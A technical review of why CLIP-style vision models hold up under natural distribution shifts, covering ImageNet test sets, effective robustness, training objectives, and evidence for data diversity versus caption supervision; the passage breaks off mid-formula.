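# Robustness of vision models trained without contrastive image-text learning

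## The test sets, the measure of robustness and the kinds of training compared

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier trained on tidy photographs may fail on photographs taken from odd angles, or on drawings of the same objects. Such a change in the images is called a natural distribution shift when it comes from how people made or collected them rather than from editing them by computer. Most research on these shifts has used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. Those networks lose accuracy on shifted images, and on several test sets a linear function of their ImageNet accuracy closely predicts the loss.

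*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million images and the text found with them on the internet. CLIP landed well above the line. Averaged over seven natural distribution shifts, CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. The reason was unclear because CLIP differed from the ImageNet models in four ways. Its training images were far more numerous and varied, it learned from free text instead of class labels, its training objective matched images to captions, and it classified by comparing a picture with the names of the classes, without having seen any labelled ImageNet examples. Radford and colleagues suggested the large, diverse dataset and the language supervision as possible causes.

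The data-diversity explanation attributes robustness to the variety of the training images. If it is right, a model trained on equally varied images without captions should also land above the line. Whether it does depends a good deal on the test set, how the line was fitted and the kind of classifier used on top of the network.

### ImageNet and five shifted test sets

ImageNet's builders searched Flickr with several queries per class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to keep the pictures that matched. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the workers' instruction: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Researchers usually report accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. This report calls that figure in-distribution (ID) accuracy and calls accuracy on a shifted set out-of-distribution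 (OOD) accuracy.

**ImageNetV2** is the mildest of the five shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using Flickr images from a similar period, the same labelling instructions and Mechanical Turk workers. The new set has 10,000 images and, as *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) notes, keeps all 1,000 classes. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The newest models gained most on the new set, whereas they should have gained least if a decade of tuning had fitted models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. A later reanalysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, traced much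 of the drop to statistical bias in how the new set was built and put the corrected figure at 3.6 points. ImageNetV2 therefore tests little more than sensitivity to small differences in how images are selected.

**ImageNet-R** (R for renditions) deliberately breaks the "photos only" rule. It has 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, shown as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys, tattoos and other renditions. It tests whether a model still recognises an object without its natural texture. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the images that showed the right object, and graduate students then checked them by hand. The researchers chose the 200 classes partly for convenience, since renditions of strawberries are easier to find than renditions of radiators, and partly to avoid classes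 that annotators could not tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

**ImageNet-Sketch** removes colour as well. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, with the black-and-white setting on, and deleted wrong results by hand. They kept all 1,000 classes, with 50 images each, and added flipped and rotated copies where fewer than 50 remained. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scores 56.5% on ImageNet and 12% on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-R includes the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for its classes, minus the mirrored duplicates, so the two sets are not independent evidence. Both consist of material that ImageNet's rules excluded but that a general scrape of the web or of Instagram probably contains, which greatly affects what a high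 score on them means.

**ImageNet-A** consists of photographs that a standard network failed to classify. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of user-labelled photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ten crops of every picture, and removed the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A second filter limited each particular confusion (Persian cat for lynx, say) to 15 cases, and people then picked clear, single-object images from what was left. For dragonflies, this process reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then to 1,452, and finally to 80. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. The graduate students who built it scored about 90%, while DenseNet-121,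 a network not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. ImageNet-A tests whether a model can classify images without the cues, such as background and colour, that are enough for a ResNet-50 on easier pictures.

For **ObjectNet**, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers photograph objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, so that a model could not rely on the usual setting or pose. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis by Ali Borji, reports 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. The licence forbids fine-tuning on the images. ImageNet classifiers can attempt only the overlapping categories, which contain 18,574 images according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The original work reported a performance drop of 40–45% relative to other benchmarks. Borji found problems with some of the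 labels, but a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them.

### Scoring on the same classes

Only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A score on any of the other test sets should be reported with in-distribution accuracy on the same classes, because choosing among 200 well-separated classes is easier than choosing among 1,000 that include dozens of similar dog breeds.

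Comparing a model's accuracy on ImageNet-R with its accuracy on full ImageNet understates the effect of the shift, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on full ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a difference of 40 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% for the same network on ordinary ImageNet photographs of those 200 classes, so the shift lowers its accuracy by 56 points. The same problem arises with ImageNet-A, since ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ImageNet photographs of its 200 classes.

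When a shifted test set keeps only some of ImageNet's classes, evaluators usually restrict the ImageNet validation set to those classes and ignore the model's outputs for all the others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does both for ImageNet-R. Papers often skip the first step and report full-ImageNet accuracy next to ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet scores. Readers can still rank models within each column of such a table, but the difference between its columns is not a robustness gap, because the columns cover different classes.

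### Effective robustness

Even with matched classes, neither the OOD accuracy nor the size of the drop is a good measure of robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but B lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5. B's slight lead may be due entirely to its being a better classifier in general.

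Their solution is to ask how well a model does compared with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. They collected 204 ImageNet models, of which 78 were "standard": trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set alone, with no special measures for robustness. For each shifted test set they fitted a line through the standard models only. The line gives a baseline β, the OOD accuracy to expect from a given ID accuracy, and effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond it:

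ρ = acc_OOD − β(acc_ID)

A model on the line has ρ = 0. Taori and colleagues give no baseline for their two-model example, but the line that Recht and colleagues published for ImageNetV2 can serve as one. In percentage points, that line is new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. An ordinary model with 80% original accuracy should score 68.6% on the shifted set, and one with 90% should score 79.7%. Model A scores 75% on the shifted set, 6.4 points above the line (ρ = +6.4), and Model B scores 76%, 3.7 points below it (ρ = −3.7). B is therefore less robust than A, although it is more accurate on both test sets.

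That line is straight in plain percentages, which works over a modest range. Over a wide range accuracy cannot follow a straight line, because it stops at 100%. Taori and colleagues therefore fit β after a logit transform, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20 on the logit scale; going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a step of 0.75. The baseline becomes

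logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

with a and b fitted separately for each test set. The prediction then goes back into ordinary percentages before the subtraction, so ρ is in accuracy points.

The measure assumes that the line describes ordinary models well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a line fitted on the closely related probit scale explained 99.6% of the variance in ImageNetV2 accuracy among 219 ImageNet models. The fit of Taori and colleagues on ObjectNet is a little looser, at 95%. Some test sets have no such line. On a set of tumour slides from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance on that task, to 95%. Because ρ measures departure from a trend, it would be meaningless there.

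On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, because the test set was filtered to remove every picture that a ResNet-50 could classify. Weaker networks make most of the same mistakes, so they all score near the 0.5% expected from guessing, whatever their ImageNet accuracy. For networks better than a ResNet-50, Taori and colleagues found that each further point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They therefore fitted one line on each side of the bend. A single line through all the models would have made strong networks look more robust because of how the test set was made. For the same reason, a big jump on ImageNet-A between two model generations is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

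Values of ρ are not comparable between test sets. The best models in the 2020 collection reached about 2 points on ImageNetV2 and 29 on ImageNet-R, where there is much more lost accuracy to recover. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy on it is about one point either way, and a ρ of half a point there could be due to sampling error.

A high ρ is not enough by itself either, because a model's ρ can rise when its accuracy on ordinary images falls. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained to resist deliberately altered images. Its gap between matched ImageNet classes and ImageNet-R was 43.5 points, against 56 for the plain ResNet-50, but it was less accurate on both sets of images. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for a gain in OOD accuracy itself, which they call relative robustness.

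The most serious difficulty is that ImageNet is in-distribution (ID) for models trained on it, but not for CLIP or a network trained on Instagram photographs. Predicting the OOD accuracy of these other models from ImageNet accuracy alone may overstate their robustness. Multi-ID effective robustness, which makes the prediction from several ID test sets, is meant to give a fairer baseline.

### How the models learn

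All the models compared here contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They differ in the task used to train the encoder. Training usually minimizes a cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to each option in some set, and the loss is larger the less probability it gives the correct one. The source of the correct answer varies from task to task.

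In **supervised classification** it comes from a label. A linear layer on top of the encoder gives a score z_c to each class c, and for an image with label y the loss is

L = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c) )

The sum runs over all classes. ImageNet models learn this way from labels that people have checked. Weakly supervised training uses the same kind of loss with cheap, noisy labels that come with the pictures, which let researchers go from a million images to billions. Radford and colleagues mention two such efforts, one that predicted ImageNet-related hashtags on Instagram photographs and one that used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images with noisy labels from 18,291 classes. The list of classes is fixed in advance, so a picture of a tricycle on a beach labeled "tricycle" trains the network to predict that class, and anything the encoder learns about beaches is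 incidental.

**Contrastive image-text learning** takes the right answer from the pairing of image and caption. CLIP has a text encoder beside the image encoder, and both produce embeddings in one shared space. Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs. For every image i and caption j in the batch the model computes s_ij, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is high when they point the same way. It then has to pick each image's own caption out of the N captions, and each caption's own image out of the N images:

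L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

Here τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply the model must separate right pairs from wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues chose this objective for its training efficiency, not for robustness. They first trained a network to write out each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than one that predicted the caption's words as an unordered bag. Switching from the bag of words to the contrastive task made learning another four times faster.

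**Self-supervised learning** uses no labels and no text, and the right answer comes from a second view of the same picture. The training program makes two altered copies of an image, by cropping it differently and changing its colours, and the network has to give compatible outputs for both. In the clustering approach, which the SwAV method made popular and the SEER models adopted, the network assigns one copy to a set of learned clusters and must predict that assignment from the other copy. In self-distillation, the approach of the DINO family, there are two networks with the same architecture. The "student" learns by gradient descent to match the output of the "teacher", and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both approaches minimise a loss of the form

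L = −Σ_k q_k(view 1) · log p_k(view 2)

where p is the prediction and q is the target: the cluster assignment in one approach, the teacher's output in the other. The obvious danger is that the network gives the same answer for every picture, which would make the two views agree perfectly and teach it nothing. Clustering methods prevent this by forcing the images in a batch to spread evenly over the clusters. DINO prevents it by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that no single k dominates and each output stays peaked.

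Some other self-supervised methods are contrastive in the general sense, since they push apart the embeddings of different images. This report still counts them as non-contrastive because it uses the term to mean only that training involved no image-text contrast. Self-supervised training also differs from CLIP's in its heavy cropping and recolouring of images, whereas CLIP's training images were altered only by a random square crop. If a self-supervised model does well on sketches, the reason might be the variety of its training images or the changes made to their colours.

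### From encoder to classifier

An embedding must be converted into one of the ImageNet labels before it can be scored on any of the test sets. There are three common ways to do this.

**Zero-shot classification** uses no labelled examples of the task. A text encoder embeds the name of each class, usually within a short phrase such as "a photo of a tricycle", and the model picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 in this way. The evaluator chooses the wording, which affects the score. When Radford and colleagues replaced the ImageNet class names with ObjectNet's own, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.3 points. An encoder trained on images alone cannot do zero-shot classification unless someone trains a text encoder to go with it.

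A **linear probe** works for any encoder. The encoder's weights stay frozen, and a linear classifier learns to map its embeddings to classes using labelled images, normally the ImageNet training set. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy mostly reflects what the encoder had already learned. But the classifier still learns from ImageNet, and this affects robustness. When Radford and colleagues replaced CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a linear probe, keeping the same encoder trained on 400 million images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points and average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

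**Fine-tuning** continues training all the encoder's weights on the target task. It usually gives the highest accuracy on that task, but it can also hide what the encoder failed to learn during pre-training, which is why Radford and colleagues preferred probes. At the time of CLIP, researchers commonly studied and released large supervised models only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues asked the teams behind the Instagram and JFT models to test them without fine-tuning if they could. A comparison between the published score of a fine-tuned Instagram model and CLIP's zero-shot score reflects differences in the classifiers as well as the training sets.

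## The case that varied training images explain robustness

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the differences between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers separately, with the number of training images and their distribution as two possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They concluded that the distribution accounts for almost all of it.

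On this account, text improves robustness only indirectly, by making it practical to train on a varied collection of images. People can label a million photographs from a fixed list of classes, but labelling hundreds of millions of miscellaneous web images would be slow and expensive. Captions already come with the images, and a model that learns from captions needs no list of classes. If the variety of images makes the model robust, another way of learning from the same images, with little or no text, should make it about as robust.

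Text made no difference to robustness when the images stayed the same. CLIP models trained on 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions followed the same trend as classifiers trained on those photographs with labels. Changes to a trained CLIP model's prompts did not explain its robustness either. But ImageNet photographs are not very varied, so to test whether varied images are enough to make a model robust without a language model, Fang and colleagues needed a dataset on which CLIP does become robust.

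### Learning from YFCC-15M without a language model

They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They started from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Another group had trained it on the YFCC-15M images, without the text, using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of each picture and pushes apart those of different pictures.

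To teach the network the names of the ImageNet classes, Fang and colleagues then searched every title and description for those names and their synonyms. If an image's text named exactly one class, they used that class as its label. They discarded all other images. This left 1.69 million images, or 11.4% of the set, covering 953 of the 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned the network on these images with the ordinary classification loss. The model never contained a text encoder, and neither stage used the ImageNet training set.

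The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model with the same image encoder, trained on all the YFCC-15M images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Because the two models have similar ImageNet accuracy, the baseline predicts similar shifted accuracy for both. Their measured shifted accuracies differ by 1.1 points, so their values of ρ can differ only slightly. Both models lie above the line for ImageNet models.

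The result is more striking because the labels were poor. One class had a single image and another had 280,351. In an early version of the procedure, drawing equally from all classes instead of at random raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%. Longer training reduced accuracy to 27.1% after five passes through the data, a drop that Fang and colleagues link to the wrong labels. Without the SimCLR stage, the same network reached only 5.7% after 20 passes. Most of the final accuracy therefore depended on what the encoder had learned from images alone.

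SimCLR is a contrastive method, so its objective might have produced the robustness. Fang and colleagues checked this with several self-supervised models trained on ImageNet, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, and found little or no effective robustness in any of them. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, did somewhat better, for reasons they could not explain, but remained far less robust than CLIP. Comparing image-only training on ImageNet and on YFCC-15M thus suggests that the images caused the robustness. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the classifiers on top also learned from different images.

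YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet more in how its images were selected than in which website they came from. It includes whatever Flickr users uploaded with some English text, without anyone hand-picking the images. A large part of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the website is an unlikely explanation for robustness.

The experiment has two main limits. First, captions still supplied the labels, so it shows that a model can do without a language encoder but not that it can do without text. Second, it used only 15 million images. OpenAI trained its own CLIP on far more and reached about twice the ImageNet accuracy, and text might add robustness at that scale that would not appear in the smaller comparison.

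### Training on less of ImageNet

To rule out training set size as a cause, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which Taori and colleagues trained models on parts of ImageNet. In one series they kept all 1,000 classes and cut the number of images per class by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In another they kept only 500, 250 or 125 classes and tested every model on the same 125 classes. Accuracy changed in both series, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not.

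Miller and colleagues took the reduction further on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They kept as few as two images per class and padded the training set back to 50,000 with altered copies. A straight line still fit the resulting models fairly well (R² = 0.89).

These experiments are weaker evidence about datasets larger than ImageNet, because a random subset of ImageNet contains the same kind of image as the whole, whereas web collections usually add new kinds as they grow. Taori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that extra data might begin to improve robustness only once a model's accuracy on the original distribution has nearly stopped rising, a stage that models trained on subsets of ImageNet would not reach. Another weakness is that the experiments used ImageNetV2, on which ρ is small even for the best models. They could have missed an effect of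 dataset size on robustness to sketches or renditions.

The class experiment is also a problem for the data-diversity explanation. A training set with 125 classes is less varied than one with 1,000 in any ordinary sense, yet ρ stayed the same. Supporters of the explanation need to specify what kind of variety they mean.

### Defining variety without reference to robustness

This explanation may be circular. Fang and colleagues replaced one whole training distribution with another and did not measure how varied either was. YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in subjects, selection and class balance as well as variety. The results support the claim that the choice of training images matters, but calling the better images "more diverse" goes beyond that claim. If the only reason to call them diverse is that they produce robust models, their diversity can't explain the robustness.

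The problem is common in machine learning. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. For 48.5%, the creators tested the dataset by measuring a model's performance, which may improve for reasons other than diversity, such as the model learning a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues also reject the common assumption that a larger dataset is automatically more diverse.

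One answer is to measure variety directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023. It takes the similarity of every pair of images in a set of n, puts the values in a matrix, divides the matrix by n and computes its eigenvalues λ_i. The score is

VS = exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

and it behaves like a count of distinct images. A set of n identical pictures scores 1, and a set of n completely dissimilar ones scores n. The difficulty is that some network has to judge the similarity. An embedding that ignores style would treat a photograph and a drawing of the same dog as near-duplicates, while one that is sensitive to style would count them as two different images. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025), a paper on text datasets, proposes checking whether a measure can tell apart groups already known to differ. A score that passed such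 a check on image collections could then predict robustness without having been defined by it.

A better reply is to define variety before training, build training sets that differ mainly in variety, and test whether models trained on the more varied sets are more robust. Two groups have done this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, found that variety did not improve robustness. They trained networks on different selections of images, then fine-tuned them on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The ID test images came from the same cameras as the fine-tuning images, and the OOD images came from other cameras. In one experiment, the networks learned 16 broad categories, each built from 4, 8 or 12 narrower ImageNet classes, with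 the total number of images fixed. Robustness was the same in all three cases. Using more classes with fewer images per class made no difference either.

The number of pre-training images did matter. Networks pre-trained on 5,000 images were about as robust as networks with no pre-training, while those pre-trained on 25,000 were clearly more robust. This is evidence against dismissing dataset size altogether, but the experiment differs from Taori and colleagues' because all of these networks were then fine-tuned on the same 129,809 wildlife photographs. After that fine-tuning, even OpenAI's CLIP models followed the same trend as networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The result may also be specific to iWildCam, since Ramanujan and colleagues note that on some other shifts, pre-trained networks and networks trained from scratch follow the same line.

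Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the style of the images instead. They used DomainNet, which shows 345 classes of objects as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. One training set consisted mostly of photographs. Another also included every other style except the one being tested, and the researchers trimmed it to a comparable size. They trained CLIP models on both sets, along with ordinary classifiers that used class labels and no text. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on 15 classes in the style that was missing from training.

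| Style tested | CLIP, mostly photographs | CLIP, other styles added | Classifier, mostly photographs | Classifier, other styles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 | 17.6 | 30.8 |
| Sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 | 15.0 | 27.4 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 35.7 |
| Doodles | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

Adding other styles helped considerably on clip art and sketches, and the classifiers gained more than CLIP on all five styles. Varied training images can therefore improve robustness without any text, even when the training set contains no labelled examples of the test style. However, Kempf and colleagues judged CLIP slightly more robust overall after accounting for accuracy on photographs.

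The gains were limited. A CLIP model also trained on sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3% on sketches, compared with 30.1% for the one trained without them. CLIP could still barely recognise doodles. Adding clip art and paintings to the training data helped it recognise sketches, but adding infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

The two studies are consistent if variety helps only when it resembles the shift in the test. More breeds of dog in the training set do not prepare a network for photos from a camera in a new place, but clip art helps prepare it for sketches. Researchers can say in advance which training images should help on which test set, so this version of the explanation is not circular. It does give up the idea that diversity is a single quantity. That idea was already in doubt after Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality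 Not Quantity* that no web source made CLIP most robust on every shift and that mixing two sources gave intermediate robustness.

### Predictions for models trained without captions

The explanation can be stated precisely with the lines used to define effective robustness. Suppose that each training distribution D has its own line β_D, so that every model trained on images from D satisfies

acc_OOD ≈ β_D(acc_ID)

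The training objective and the number of images can change acc_ID, which moves a model along the line, but only a change in the kind of images moves it to another line. Effective robustness is then the distance between two lines:

ρ ≈ β_D(acc_ID) − β(acc_ID)

where β is the usual baseline from ImageNet models. Two models with the same training images and the same ID accuracy should have the same ρ, whatever their objectives. All of this takes ImageNet accuracy as the reference. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), which uses several ID test sets, suggests that zero-shot CLIP has no effective robustness gain at all, in which case there would be little to explain.

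**Hashtag-trained models** should lie above the ImageNet line, because Instagram probably contains many of the renditions that ImageNet's rules excluded. Choosing hashtags related to ImageNet classes makes the subjects more like ImageNet's, but many of the styles should remain. The gain should therefore be largest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

If varied training images explain robustness, JFT-trained models should also lie above the line, because JFT-300M covers far more classes than ImageNet. In an early result, Taori and colleagues found a JFT-trained network slightly below the line on ImageNetV2, but that test set leaves so little room for improvement that the result is only weak evidence against the prediction.

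If varied training images explain robustness, image-only models should be robust when trained on varied web images and close to the line when trained on ImageNet. The most informative comparison would use the same method on both kinds of data. A drop in ordinary accuracy would not refute the prediction. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), a study of image-only contrastive training, found that adding images from a different dataset brought little or no benefit, and suggests that very varied images may make the training task too easy. That would make a model less accurate but leave it on the same line.

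DINOv2 and DINOv3 are less suitable for this test than their size suggests. According to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), their developers used benchmark images as queries to find similar training images, and also added benchmark training images directly, repeating some up to 100 times. If these models do well, the reason may be the variety of their training images or this selection.

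In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the claim that the training objective does not matter. They trained CLIP and DINO encoders with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images, giving captions only to CLIP, and then fitted linear probes. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. The two are equally robust, as the explanation predicts. But for these ImageNet scores, the line Recht and colleagues published gives expected ImageNetV2 scores of 52.8% and 53.5%, so neither encoder shows noticeable effective robustness. The experiment therefore supports the claim that captions make no difference, but not the claim that varied images help.

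The linear probes may be partly responsible, because they were trained on ImageNet. The problem is worse with fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. A JFT or Instagram model that shows no effective robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet may have had some beforehand.

Repeating the YFCC experiment at CLIP's full scale could provide much stronger evidence against this explanation. Researchers would train an encoder without text on CLIP's training images, fit its classifier with labels for those images instead of ImageNet labels, and compare the two models at equal ImageNet accuracy. If CLIP were well above the line on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet while the text-free model stayed on it, varied images could not be the main cause. A CLIP model that became robust after training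 only on ImageNet-like photographs would also count against the explanation.

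## The case that text supervision adds robustness of its own

A caption usually names what a picture shows and leaves out its style. A photograph and a pencil sketch of a dog may both have the caption "dog asleep on a sofa". Contrastive image-text training pulls each image towards its caption, so it pulls the photograph and the sketch towards the same point. Image-only training matches each picture only with altered copies of itself, so it does nothing to connect the two, and SimCLR even pushes them apart. On this view, robustness requires both varied images and a training signal that indicates which differences between them do not matter, and captions provide that signal.

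### How captions could make a model ignore style

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a theorem. They treat a caption as an altered copy of the image, like a crop, and assume that training makes the embedding as informative as possible about that copy. A classifier fitted to the embeddings of images in one style will work as well as possible in every other style if the copies preserve the correct label, every style has the same set of possible copies, and the encoder places every style in the same region of the embedding space.

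Cropping and recolouring preserve the label, but a cropped sketch is still a sketch, so sketches and photographs have different sets of copies. Captions come close to meeting this condition, although some mention the style. CLIP's loss does not enforce the condition about regions, so the theorem does not guarantee that CLIP is robust.

Ruan and colleagues tested the idea on PACS, a dataset of objects in four styles, by changing which images the encoder had to treat as equivalent. Encoders did very badly on new styles when training matched each image only with altered copies of itself, or only with images of the same class in the same style. They did well when the match could come from any style, even if this was allowed only 10% of the time. Captions that only occasionally omit style might therefore be enough to make an encoder robust to new styles.

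These matches came from class labels, not text. A label or hashtag "dog" on both the photograph and the sketch would connect them just as a caption does. The argument therefore distinguishes image-only training from any training that names the object, but it gives no reason to expect captions to work better than labels.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that captions do have such an advantage. In their example, cows vary a lot in appearance but nearly always stand on grass, which looks much the same everywhere. A classifier trained on labels learns to rely on the grass because it is the steadier cue. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The cow feature z_cow varies around y with variance σ², while the grass feature z_grass hardly varies and agrees with the class in a share p of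 the training images. A contrastive model's score for class y is then approximately

score(y) ≈ w · y · z_cow + (2p − 1) · y · z_grass

where w = 1 + σ² if the captions describe how each cow looks, and w = 1 if they only name the animal. With σ = 1 and p close to 1, detailed captions give the cow twice the weight of the grass, and bare names give the two equal weight. On images with the wrong background, the theory gives 69% accuracy for detailed captions and 50%, which is chance, for bare names. The ordinary classifier gets at most 33%.

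The proof assumes linear encoders and a background that barely varies. Xue and colleagues also trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two captioned datasets, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models had greater effective robustness than the classifiers, meaning higher OOD accuracy relative to their ID accuracy, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced this advantage. But the contrastive models also had lower ID accuracy, so their OOD accuracy was about the same as the classifiers'.

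### Captions against labels on the same images

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared the two kinds of training in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*. Like Fang and colleagues, they selected images by searching captions for class names. They trained one ResNet-50 on these images and their full captions with CLIP's loss, and another on the same images with only the matched class labels and the ordinary classification loss. The title can mislead because "caption supervision" includes labels taken from captions. The table gives accuracy in percent for three web sources. ImageNet-R scores can exceed ImageNet scores because ImageNet-R has fewer classes.

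| Training images | Learned from | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, 3.9 million | Captions | 23.8 | 16.4 | 4.0 |
| YFCC, 3.9 million | Labels | 20.8 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| CC12M, 2.4 million | Captions | 18.9 | 29.3 | 12.6 |
| CC12M, 2.4 million | Labels | 21.1 | 32.4 | 12.7 |
| LAION, 2.6 million | Captions | 33.2 | 39.8 | 21.7 |
| LAION, 2.6 million | Labels | 31.3 | 29.9 | 25.9 |

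The YFCC rows are the best evidence here that text supervision adds robustness. Training on captions instead of labels nearly doubled accuracy on both shifted sets, and higher in-distribution accuracy does not explain all of the gain. Another contrastive model, trained on 4 million random YFCC pairs, scored only 19.1% on ImageNet but 11.0% on ImageNet-R, above the label-trained model's 8.5%.

This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, whose classifier without a text encoder almost matched CLIP on YFCC. But their network had first learned from all the YFCC images with SimCLR, whereas Feuer and colleagues' classifier had only the noisy labels. Training on labels may therefore have done poorly on YFCC because bad labels are hard to learn from, not because text has a benefit of its own.

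On the other two sources, captions had no consistent advantage. With more LAION data, labels did better on ImageNet-R. A classifier trained on 8 million matched images scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 48.9% on ImageNet-R, while a contrastive model trained on 13.7 million images with captions scored 35.1% and 42.5%.

Both kinds of training also benefited about equally from more varied images. In an experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, Feuer and colleagues added 454,000 LAION images to the training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by only about a point, but accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 16.3% to 34.2% for the contrastive model and from 23.0% to 41.8% for the classifier.

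The detail in captions mattered less than Xue and colleagues' theory suggests. When Feuer and colleagues blanked out every caption word that was not part of a class name or the test prompt, in-distribution accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% and average accuracy under shift fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. Both fell by nearly a fifth, so the extra words improved accuracy overall, with little sign of a separate effect on robustness. However, the test used only ImageNet photographs, which vary little in style, so there was little stylistic variation for captions to leave out. Feuer and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly indirectly, by selecting images and supplying labels.

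Text can also improve a supervised classifier without any captions. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used a frozen language model to embed one description of each class. They then added a term to the classification loss:

L = L_class + (λ/N²) · ‖S_image − S_text‖²

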